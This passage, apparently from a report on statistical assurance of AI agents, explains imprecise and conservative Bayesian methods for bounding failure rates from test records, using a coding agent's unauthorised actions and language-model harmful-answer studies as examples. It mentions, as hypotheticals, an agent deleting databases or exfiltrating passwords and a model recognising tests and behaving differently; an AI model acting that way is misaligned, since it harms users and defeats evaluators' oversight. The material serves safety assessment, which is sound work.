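| Anteater set | 0.40% to 0.80% | 1.11% to 2.47% |
| Weighted inference, any weight | 0.50% to 0.75% | 1.75% to 3.24% |
| Weighted inference, at least half the weight on the analysis with experts | 0.50% to 0.69% | 1.75% to 2.56% |

If weighted inference allows any weight, then oddly, expert opinion can only make the range wider. When the experts agree with the tests, the test-only analysis determines both ends of the range, and when they disagree, the range widens. Requiring at least half the weight to go to the analysis that includes the experts lets their agreement narrow the range slightly, but the range after 12 failures then leaves out the observed 3%.

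Walter and Coolen designed another set to give a narrower range of probabilities when test results agree with the experts. They describe each beta prior by two new coordinates, n₀ − 2 and n₀(y − ½). Each test result then moves every prior in the set by the same step, so the set keeps its shape. The range of probabilities depends on how wide the set looks from a fixed point on the graph. A long, thin set pointing away from that point looks narrow. Results that agree with the experts push the set further away along its length, so it looks narrower and the range shrinks. Conflicting results push it sideways, so more of its long side is visible and the range grows. Walter and Coolen gave the set curved sides, like a boat, to make the range shrink faster when the agreement is strong. In one of their examples, the range after strong agreement was about half as wide as the rectangle's. However,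 few experts could say directly which boat shape represents their opinion, so the assessor would again have to work backwards from imagined results.

Some conflicts may call for a stronger reaction than any of these. Walter and colleagues note that a severe contradiction can lead people to doubt everything they thought they knew about a problem, and to trust the experts and the tests together less than the tests alone. Bayesian methods, with one prior or many, add the prior's information to the data's, so they have difficulty representing this reaction.

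### Contaminating the prior

Walley's set varies the guess and the strength but keeps to the beta family. Robust Bayesian analysis often begins with one base prior and asks what happens if it is partly wrong. In the ε-contamination model, the assessor considers every prior of the form

(1 − ε) · base prior + ε · Q

where Q can be any probability distribution at all. With ε = 10%, the assessor keeps 90% of the probability where the base prior puts it and lets the remaining 10% go anywhere.

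Take a claim about the failure rate, for example that it is below 1%. Let P be the probability that the base prior gives the claim after the data, and let k = ε/(1 − ε). The lower and upper posterior probabilities of the claim are

lower = P/(1 + k · r₀)

upper = (P + k · r₁)/(1 + k · r₁)

The ratio r₀ measures how well the best rival explanation fits the data. To find it, the assessor takes the best-fitting failure rate among those that make the claim false, then divides the probability of the data at that rate by the probability of the data under the base prior. The other ratio, r₁, is calculated the same way from the failure rates that make the claim true. The statistician Peter Huber published these formulas in 1973, and Al-Labadi and Evans prove them in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015).

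The lower probability comes from the worst possible Q, which puts all its probability on the best rival. Before the data, the weight of this rival relative to the base prior is k. Bayes' rule multiplies k by r₀, because the rival fits the data r₀ times as well as the base prior does. Suppose ε is 10%, so k is 1/9, and the base prior gives the claim a probability of 95% after the data. If the best rival fits three times as well as the base prior, the lower probability is 0.95/(1 + 3/9), or 0.71. If it fits 300 times as well, the lower probability is 0.95/(1 + 300/9), or about 0.03. The base prior gives 95% in both cases, but in the second the conclusion depends almost entirely on that prior being right.

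The coding agent shows the same pattern. After two failures in 400 tasks, the single prior with a guess of 0.5% and a strength of 500 gives a 97% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. With 10% contamination, the range is 89% to 97%. After 12 failures instead, the same prior gives a 97% probability that the rate is below 2.5%. But the best-fitting rival, a rate of 3%, makes the data about 246 times as likely as the prior did, and the range with 10% contamination is 3% to 99.9%. The company could report either claim with 97% confidence, but only the first remains well supported when there is a small doubt about the prior.

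Al-Labadi and Evans show that, in general, small changes to the prior have little effect on the conclusions they study when the prior and data do not conflict, but may have a large effect when they do. In their example, the prior is centred on a 20% success rate and there are 20 trials. Three successes cause no conflict, and the data are only 1.4 times as probable under the best-fitting rate as under the prior. Seventeen successes cause a severe conflict, and the ratio rises to about 46,000. Checking for conflict therefore also shows the assessor when the choice of prior may determine the answer.

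The objection to these bounds is that the worst Q is unreasonable. Nobody gave a 10% chance to a failure rate of exactly 3% before the tests, and the method effectively uses the results to pick this number. With a less extreme Q that spreads its 10% evenly over all failure rates from 0% to 100%, the claim that the rate is below 2.5% still has a probability of about 0.7 after 12 failures, instead of 0.03. The low figure shows that the claim could lose most of its support, but gives little idea of how likely that is.

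The density-ratio class rules out such spikes. It contains priors whose shape stays within stated bounds of the base prior, and *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) develops fast ways to compute with it. If the assessor allows the prior odds of any claim to be up to ten times higher or lower than the base prior implies, the posterior odds can also differ by a factor of up to ten. A claim with a posterior probability of 95% under the base prior then gets a range of 66% to 99.5%. This range is the same whether or not the data conflicted with the prior, so the density-ratio class lacks the sensitivity to conflict that makes contamination useful.

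Making the set of priors larger is not always safer. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) proves that robust Bayesian conclusions can become brittle when the assessor fixes only a finite number of the prior's features, such as an average, and leaves the rest unspecified. To get a useful range, an assessor has to exclude some priors and be able to defend that choice.

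### Single priors that give way

Some statisticians deal with conflict by choosing a single prior that loses its influence when the data contradict it. Whether a prior does this depends on its tails, the probability it gives to values far from its centre. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, review 50 years of work on priors with heavy tails, which fall off slowly.

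Suppose an expert's prior for some quantity is a normal distribution centred on 0 with a variance of 1, and a measurement with the same variance gives 10. The posterior mean is 5, halfway between them, and it would still be halfway if the measurement had been 1,000. If the prior is instead a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with the same centre and a scale of 1, the posterior mean is about 9.8. The posterior mean stays close to the measurement because the Cauchy prior gives much more probability to the expert being badly wrong.

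The result reverses if the measurement has the heavy tails instead. With a normal prior and Cauchy measurement errors, the posterior mean is about 0.2, because a large measurement error is now more plausible than an extreme true value. If both have heavy tails, the posterior has two peaks, near 0 and near 10. Heavy tails on one source therefore settle a conflict in favour of the other, which the analyst trusted more. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, describe this as the purpose of heavy tails. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) explicitly assumes that the data can be trusted and applies heavy tails to the prior. That assumption is often in dispute for safety tests that may not represent real use. O'Hagan and Pericchi add that the existing proofs cover much simpler models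 than those analysts commonly use.

A mixture prior works in a similar way and is easy to apply to failure rates. It combines the expert's prior with a vague one:

(1 − w) · expert's prior + w · vague prior

Medical statisticians use such mixtures to borrow information from earlier trials. According to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), w can be read as the probability that the earlier information is irrelevant to the new trial. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) likewise takes a weight of 0.2 to mean a 20% chance of conflict.

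The formula is the same as for contamination, but here the analyst chooses one vague prior in advance. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards whichever part of the prior gave the data a higher probability. Suppose the coding agent's prior is 90% the expert's and 10% a flat distribution over all failure rates. After two failures in 400 tasks, the flat part's weight falls to about 0.1%, and the estimate stays at 0.5%. After 12 failures instead, its weight rises to 37%, the estimate is 2.2%, and the 95% credible interval runs from about 1% to 4.6%, compared with 0.9% to 2.5% under the expert's prior alone.

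Walter and colleagues write that only imprecise models react reliably to prior-data conflict. The mixture is a single prior, but it can react too, and readers can see signs of conflict directly in the weight on its vague part. However, its reaction depends on choices that are hard to justify, as the next table shows for 12 failures in 400 tasks.

| Vague prior | Its weight before the tests | Its weight after 12 failures | Estimated failure rate |
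|---|---|---|---|
| Flat from 0% to 100% | 10% | 37% | 2.2% |
| Flat from 0% to 100% | 50% | 84% | 3.0% |
| Flat from 0% to 10% | 10% | 85% | 3.0% |

A flat prior from 0% to 100% puts most of its probability on implausibly high failure rates, so it predicts 12 failures poorly and gains weight slowly. Narrowing it to rates below 10% has about the same effect as raising its starting weight from 10% to 50%. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) studies this problem.

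Other methods use the data to set the weight. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes one that adds the smallest vague part needed for the data to pass a conflict check at the 0.05 level. For the coding agent, a flat part of about 5% would be enough, but the expert's prior would still dominate the estimate. It would keep 78% of the weight after the tests, and the estimate would be 2.0%, a third below the observed rate. *WOW* (2025) warns that adaptive weights can still give earlier information too much influence when it conflicts with new data.

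An analyst could also combine the two approaches by letting w vary over a range and reporting the resulting set of estimates. Software such as the *bayprior* package (2026) is making such comparisons easier by combining tools for eliciting priors, checking them for conflict, testing how sensitive the results are to them, and building robust mixtures.

### Partial priors with controlled error rates

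The methods so far ensure that conclusions follow from the priors, but not that they are usually correct. Martin (2022), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference across a spectrum of partial prior information*, tries to add a guarantee about errors. He places Bayesian statistics, which uses one prior, at one end of a scale and frequentist statistics at the other. He argues that frequentists, who are usually said to use no prior, in effect allow every prior because they have no grounds to exclude any. Someone who knows a little, but not enough to choose one prior, belongs in between, and Martin represents their knowledge with a credal set.

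He then requires the lower and upper probabilities to be valid. For example, a true claim should receive an upper probability of 5% or less in at most 5% of cases, whichever prior in the set is right, and the same holds for any other percentage. An assessor who rejects claims with upper probabilities below 5% will then rarely reject true ones.

The simplest valid method ignores the experts. It scores each possible failure rate by assuming that rate is true and calculating the probability of a test result that fits it no better than the actual result does. The upper probability of a claim is the highest score among the rates that make it true, and the lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its opposite. After 12 failures in 400 tasks, the claim that the rate is below 1% has an upper probability of about 0.001. The expert's prior gave a 97% probability that the rate is below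 2.5%, but this method gives that claim a range from 0 to about 0.6. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) notes that nothing can be learned by applying the generalised Bayes rule to a set containing every prior, because every posterior is then possible too. Scoring the rates directly avoids this problem.

This method is valid under every prior, so expert knowledge can help only by making its answers more precise. Martin found this surprisingly hard to achieve. In his examples, several natural ways of including a partial prior, among them Walley's generalised Bayes rule, gave less precise answers than ignoring the prior altogether. Two other ways of combining the evidence did better, but he could not prove that they were valid. He then applied a mathematical correction to one of them and obtained a method that was provably valid and more precise in his examples. His later *Regularized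 e-processes* (2024) extends the use of partial priors to guarantees that hold no matter when the tester decides to stop.

The guarantee depends on the credal set. If every expert in the set considered the true failure rate nearly impossible, the promised error rates may not hold. A serious conflict between the prior and the data is a sign that this may have happened. An assessor could then fall back on the method that ignores the experts. Its guarantee does not depend on any opinion about the failure rate, but it still requires the test tasks to be a fair sample of real ones.

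### When the tests are unrepresentative

All the calculations above treat the 400 test tasks as random draws from the company's ordinary work, and if that assumption is wrong, varying the prior cannot correct it. In the earlier example of a test with too many database tasks, correcting for the company's mix of work lowered the observed failure rate from 3% to 0.6%. None of the ranges for 12 failures in the first table includes 0.6%. Heavy-tailed and mixture priors do even worse because they move the estimate towards the misleading 3%.

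The company can do better by estimating each kind of task separately. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates a model's overall failure probability as a weighted average across areas of use, and lets the priors for each area vary separately. A simple version for the coding agent applies Walley's model to each kind of task, with prior guesses from 0.1% to 1% and strengths from 100 to 1,000. Database tasks, with 11 failures in 200, get a range of 1.0% to 4.0%. All other tasks, with one failure in 200, get 0.17% to 0.92%. Database tasks make up 2% of the company's work, so the weighted overall range is 0.18% to 0.98%, compared with 0.93% to 2.6% when the tests were pooled.

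This correction depends on accurate weights. If database work made up 20% of the company's tasks, the range would be 0.33% to 1.5%. The company should also choose the categories before it sees the results, since someone could make almost any bad test record look better by searching afterwards for a rare kind of task that contains most of the failures.

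## What can a test record without failures prove about reliability?

Suppose the company tests its coding agent on n tasks and sees no serious unauthorised action. If the tasks are independent and share a failure rate p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Classical statisticians find a 95% upper limit on the failure rate by setting this chance to 5% and solving for p. This limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tasks the limit is about 0.3%, and the company would need 2,995 clean tasks to bring it down to 0.1%.

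A confidence limit alone cannot give the probability that the failure rate is below it, because that probability also depends on a prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that with few or no failures, the result depends heavily on which prior the assessor picks. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, a flat prior gives a 63% probability that the rate is at most 0.1%. The expert's prior described earlier, with a guess of 0.5% and a strength of 500, gives about 30%.

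### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some target ε, instead of a full prior. (Here ε is a failure rate, not the contamination fraction of the previous section.) The company wants to know whether the rate is at most b, a required bound less strict than ε. Infinitely many priors are consistent with the assessor's statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that the rate is at most b.

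By Bayes' rule, the probability that the failure rate is at most b, given a clean record, is A/(A + B). A is the chance of a clean record from failure rates up to b, weighted by the prior, and B is the same quantity for rates above b. The least favourable prior makes A as small and B as large as possible.

The assessor's statement places a probability of θ somewhere between 0 and ε. In that stretch a clean record is least likely at ε itself, so the least favourable prior puts all of θ there, which contributes θ(1 − ε)^n to A. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the least favourable prior puts it all above b. A clean record is most likely there if the rate is only just above b, which makes B equal to (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n. The lowest posterior probability of the claim is therefore

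θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the same two-point prior as the solution to their Theorem 1, and Zhao and colleagues' more general formula reduces to this one when there are no failures. No prior reaches the minimum exactly, because the second point must lie slightly above b, but priors can come arbitrarily close. Such a strange prior matters even if nobody believes it, because the assessor has said nothing that excludes it.

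Suppose the target failure rate is 0.01% and the required bound is 0.1%. A task without a failure is slightly more likely under the target rate than under the bound, so 1,000 of them multiply the odds in favour of the claim by (0.9999/0.999)^1,000, or about 2.5. An assessor who starts 90% confident in the claim, with odds of 9 to 1, ends with odds of about 22 to 1.

| Confidence θ before the tests | Lowest probability after 1,000 clean tasks | After 5,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to reach 95% |
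|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% | 830 |
| 50% | 71% | 99% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21% | 91% | 5,710 |

The worried assessor in the last row can justify little confidence after 1,000 tasks without a failure, but a good deal after 5,000. The conservative method requires fewer than the classical 2,995 tasks for an assessor who begins with strong evidence, and more for the other two.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A classical analysis by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10%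 confident needs 476 million.

The choice of target also affects how much testing is needed. If the 90% assessor had chosen a target of 0.09% instead of 0.01%, reaching 95% confidence would take 7,466 clean tasks instead of 830, because rates of 0.09% and 0.1% are hard to tell apart. No number of clean tasks can support a bound stricter than the target. The assessor has given no reason to think the rate is below the target, so a prior that puts no probability there remains possible.

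### Why the upper end stays at 100%

These figures are the lower ends of ranges whose upper end is 100% for all three assessors, both before and after the tests. After 1,000 clean tasks, the ranges are 96% to 100%, 71% to 100% and 21% to 100%. The assessor who is 90% confident of meeting the target has not said how the other 10% is distributed. It could all be on a failure rate of 0.05%, which misses the target but satisfies the required bound. The claim would then be certain from the start and would remain certain after clean tests.

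The assessor might add that there is a 10% chance of a failure rate above 0.1%. That would lower the upper end of the range to 90% before testing, but a single clean task would return it to 100%, because the whole 10% might sit at a failure rate of 100%, which one success rules out. To keep the upper end below 100% after testing, the assessor would also have to say how bad the agent could plausibly be. This hardly matters for a safety decision, since the company needs the lower end, but the width of such a range is not a sign that experts disagree.

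### Future tasks and records with failures

A company about to deploy an agent may care less about the agent's failure rate than about whether it will run for the next month without an accident. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that the next m tasks will all succeed. The assessor can give probabilities for several ranges of failure rate, and the test record can include failures.

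The least favourable prior depends on the question. Here the most damaging failure rate is an intermediate one, because a high rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests and a very low one would cause few failures afterwards. For the assessor with 90% confidence and 1,000 clean tasks, the most damaging rate is about 0.08%, and the probability that the next 1,000 tasks will also be clean is at least 88%.

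Salako and Muhammad compare their results with those from a flat prior. They give the conservative method only the probabilities that this prior assigns to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The table shows how many tests the software needs before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46 demands correctly.

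| Failures in the tests | Total tests needed, flat prior | Total tests needed, conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

If no failures occur, the tester needs about 42,000 fewer tests with the flat prior. This reduction comes entirely from the prior's smooth shape inside the three ranges, and an assessor would rarely have evidence for that shape.

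When the record includes failures, the assessor must say more about their prior beliefs. If they say only that they are 90% confident the failure rate is at most 0.01%, all of that 90% might be assigned to a rate of exactly zero. A single failure would rule out a rate of zero, so the lowest probability that the rate is at most 0.01% would be zero however many successes followed. Salako and Muhammad therefore need at least three ranges of failure rate, so that the assessor can describe software that is very reliable but not perfect. Zhao and colleagues solve the same problem by adding a minimum failure rate, the best that current technology could achieve.

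Suppose the coding agent's minimum failure rate is one in a million. For the assessor who began at 90%, one failure in 1,000 tasks cuts the lowest probability that the rate is at most 0.1% from 96% to about 2%. Reaching 95% would then take 7,660 tasks in total, compared with 830 if none had failed. The fall is steep because the assessor's 90% might lie at the minimum rate, where the chance of a failure in 1,000 tasks is about one in a thousand. For cars, Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles with one death would support a bound of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. A flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles, and the conservative method requires 3.88 billion.

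Aircraft software has a much longer future to survive. According to Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, one aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights, while tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. They argue that certification works because inspectors become confident that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If q is the probability that it has none, and r is its failure rate per flight if it does have some, then

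probability of n flights without failure = q + (1 − q)(1 − r)^n

The first term does not shrink as n grows. To guard against possible faults, regulators need enough test flights to trust a small fleet for perhaps six months. Those months of operation without failures then justify the next, larger period. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

The company could expand its use of the coding agent in the same gradual way. But nobody could reasonably claim that an agent built on a language model has no faults, so q is close to zero and there is no floor. Even an agent that just meets the 0.01% target has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure.

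### When more clean tests lower confidence

All the results so far assume that the tests are independent. Suppose instead that the company picks one code repository at random and draws every test task from it. Suppose also that the agent always fails in one repository out of every 1,000 and never fails in the others. Its failure rate over all tasks is 0.1%, but the chance of a clean record is 99.9%, whether the company runs ten tasks or a million. Every task after the first has the same result as the first, so it provides no new information.

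Salako and Zhao represent such cases with a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It adds to the failure rate p a second unknown, λ, which is the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If it is larger, successes and failures tend to come in runs. The chance of n successes is

(1 − p) · [1 − p(1 − λ)/(1 − p)]^(n − 1)

When λ is 1, the part in square brackets equals 1, and the chance of a clean record is 1 − p for any n, as in the repository example.

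The assessor now also states a probability φ that the results are positively correlated, meaning that they come in runs. The least favourable prior puts this probability on an agent that slightly exceeds the required bound and has perfectly correlated results. If φ is no larger than 1 − θ, and the assessor rules out negative correlation, the lowest probability of the claim becomes

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b)]

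The table applies this to the coding agent, for an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the 0.01% target and needs a bound of 0.1%.

| Clean tasks | No doubt about independence | 1% chance of correlation | 5% chance of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 91.6% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 37.8% | 10.8% |

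Confidence rises at first because tasks completed without failure make it less likely that the agent is dangerous with independent results. It later falls because they also make it less likely that the agent only just meets its target. Such an agent would be expected to fail about five times in 50,000 tasks, so a clean record that long is very unlikely. If results are perfectly correlated, the same record has a probability of 99.9%, and the posterior probability of perfect correlation keeps growing.

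When prior evidence is weak, testing may be useless from the start. Suppose an assessor sees a 50% chance that an agent meets the reliability target and a 50% chance that its test results are correlated. Dangerous agents might then all have perfectly correlated results. The lowest probability that the agent meets the target falls to 48% after 1,000 tasks without a failure and 38% after 5,000.

An agent's continued success need not reduce a careful person's confidence in it. Someone who thought the agent might be far better than its target would find a long clean record easy to explain. The figure falls because the assessor's stated beliefs do not exclude a more worrying explanation. Salako and Zhao mention two practical ones, test tasks that happen to be easy and a faulty check that misses errors. More tests of the same kind cannot rule out either. The company would do better to draw tasks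 from many repositories and plant some known violations to see whether its graders catch them.

### Nuclear reactors and self-driving cars

An earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), applies this reasoning to the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At Sizewell B, a British power station, the target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based system and one in 10,000 for a hardwired backup. Salako and Zhao imagine three assessors who start with full priors that give the stricter target a probability of 60%, 63% or 83%. Each also allows a 5% chance of positive correlation and a 5% chance of negative correlation, in which failures and successes tend to alternate. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence each can justify rises to a peak and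 then falls towards zero. The doubt about negative correlation makes almost no difference, because a long run of successes is strong evidence against alternation.

Reactor protection software may be simple enough to contain no faults. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 70% confident that it has none. Perfect software would certainly pass every test, so more clean tests can no longer undermine confidence. But they cannot raise it to 100% either, because perfectly correlated results would look the same. As the tests continue, the lowest probability approaches θ/(θ + φ(1 − b)), which is about 93% with a 5% doubt about independence.

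If an assessor rules out the possibility that a system never fails, even a small doubt about whether its tests are independent can greatly weaken what a clean record shows. Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 tests without a failure and a target of one failure in 100,000 demands. If the tests are certainly independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0047%. If there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, they report that this upper bound rises to about 10%, more than 2,000 times higher.

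Self-driving cars rely on machine learning, so nobody expects their software to be free of faults. For these cars, Salako and Zhao set a required bound of one fatal event per 100 million miles and a target 100 times stricter. A long record without deaths again eventually lowers the confidence that an assessor can justify, but a record with a few failures can allow confidence to approach 100%. Perfectly correlated results would be all failures or all successes, so a mixed record rules out perfect correlation. Each failure still greatly increases the number of miles required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

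This recovery depends on strong evidence from before the tests. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's probability of positive correlation was at least as high as their confidence in the target, the lowest probability stays at zero no matter how many miles follow without a failure. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to check whether their prior evidence is strong enough before they pay for the tests.

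### What the guarantee depends on

Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute". The method guarantees the lowest probability only for a particular claim, given a particular statement of prior belief, model of the tests and record. A prior that is conservative about the failure rate may be less conservative about the next 1,000 tasks. A later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), shows that it may also be less conservative when the record leaves something out.

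The later paper concerns a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose it fails once after a long clean record. Enough further successes will restore the assessor's 95% confidence if the log doesn't show which type of failure occurred. But if the log shows the type and the assessor has stated a minimum only for the overall failure rate, no number of successes will restore it.

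An assessor's confidence in the coding agent, for example, might rest on the belief that it occasionally deletes a database but never copies passwords to an outside server. A log entry for a copied password would refute that belief, but an entry that records only "one failure" would not. Leaving out the type of failure therefore makes the supposedly cautious analysis more optimistic. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of types that could have occurred and using the lowest result.

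A clean record also applies to a particular system and setting. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version, so the company would have to restart its tests after each update to its agent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to carry over part of a record when a car moves to conditions that are probably no more dangerous. However, the agent's test tasks may differ from real use in ways that nobody has measured.

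The method removes the need to justify the whole shape of a prior, but the assessor still needs evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations or on a simple safety system that engineers can verify by ordinary means. For the coding agent, this system could be a permission check that blocks deletions whatever the model attempts. The company should not base θ on the 1,000 clean tasks it then uses for the update, since that would count the evidence twice. Zhao and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to justify a prior strong enough for the very low accident rates that people want from self-driving cars.

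If experts cannot agree on θ, the cautious choice is the lowest value the evidence leaves open, because the guaranteed probability rises with θ. If the least confident expert puts θ at 10% and the most confident at 90%, the company could claim a probability of only 21% after 1,000 clean tasks, although the most confident expert's value would justify 96%. After 5,000 clean tasks, the two figures would be 91% and 99.9%, provided both experts were sure the tests were independent.

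## How far do tests of a language model predict its behaviour in use?

The coding agent completed the company's 1,000 test tasks without a failure, which puts its failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for similar tasks and only if it behaves the same way at work. Tests of a language model can mislead in three ways. The model may answer the same request differently each time, so a short test can miss a rare bad answer. Users may bring tasks that the tests left out. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Using a set of priors does not solve any of these problems, because the assessor updates every prior on the same test results. The assessor may also need a range of assumptions about how those results relate to behaviour in use.

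### Rare answers to the same question

Most safety tests put each question to a model once or a few times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five open models 10,000 times each. The table shows the share of questions that drew at least one answer that an automated judge rated harmful.

| Model | One answer per question | 10,000 answers per question |
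|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some questions, a model gives a harmful answer only once in 10,000 or more samples. Almost any test would miss answers this rare, but at a rate of one in 10,000, a model asked such a question a million times would give about 100 harmful answers.

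Sampling every question 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common, sample from the altered model, and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all answers estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

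The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. The altered model must also produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If it rarely produces one of them, most estimates will be too low. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well such samplers reproduce a model's rare behaviour. They drew a billion responses from a small model and picked out 21 cases, such as swearing in reply to a particular prompt, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. None of the methods they tried, including one adapted from Angell and colleagues, reproduced the model's real behaviour accurately with little compute. The less accurate samplers also gave less accurate probabilities. Angell and colleagues report some estimates as low as five in a trillion, which is far too low for brute-force sampling to check, so these deserve much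 less trust than their estimates near one in 10,000.

One can also prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a sequence gives the exact chance that an answer begins with that sequence. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for beginnings that are already harmful and add up their probabilities. The sum cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, however many beginnings they miss.

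In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked a small Llama model for software packages to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 9.2% for the probability of one. Their search proved that the probability was at least four in 100 million. This bound needs no confidence level, but it applies only to one prompt, one group of sampling settings and one definition of harm. An answer counted as harmful if it named any of three packages, even though some of these answers also warned that such hacking is illegal. A lower bound can refute a claim that a model never gives a harmful answer, but showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound, for which Nazeri and colleagues still rely on ordinary sampling.

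*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the beta-binomial model with a separate prior and posterior for each prompt. After every answer, the method picks the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the overall result. On two tests of AI agents, it needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than testing all prompts equally. It saved little on a set of 100 harmful requests, because the language model responded to nearly all of them in the same way.

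The posteriors also show problems that can't be seen in a single run. In one run, an agent answered 17 of 27 web-search questions correctly, but repeated runs suggested that it had a success rate above 90% on only about six. There was a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the 100 harmful requests less than 2% of the time. These probabilities depend on the priors and on treating the prompts as independent, and they cover only the prompts in the test.

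### New questions and new kinds of failure

Results for one prompt may not carry over even to a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 of their questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

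Testing many questions makes it possible to forecast the worst of those still to come. Let F be the share of questions whose probability of a harmful answer is at most some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds the threshold is

1 − F^n

If one question in 1,000 exceeds a given level, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions will exceed it is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their rewordings and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. However, they split the rewordings at random, so both parts came from the same 309 questions. The predictions may be much less accurate when users ask about something else.

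A developer can often fix the failures it has seen, so it may care more about unseen ones. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next task will bring a new kind of failure. They imagine a gambler who bets that this chance is below some threshold. The gambler gains money on each task without a new kind of failure and loses money on each new kind. The 95% limit is the lowest threshold at which the gambler has multiplied the starting money by 20. The developer can check this limit after every task and stop testing whenever it is low enough, without weakening the guarantee.

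Li and colleagues tried the method on real sessions with coding agents, in which they identified 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. An automated grader reduced the number of sessions that needed a fully reliable label to 896, but increased the total to 8,943. A limit of 10% is far too high for serious failures, and the method counts a harmless new failure the same as a disastrous one.

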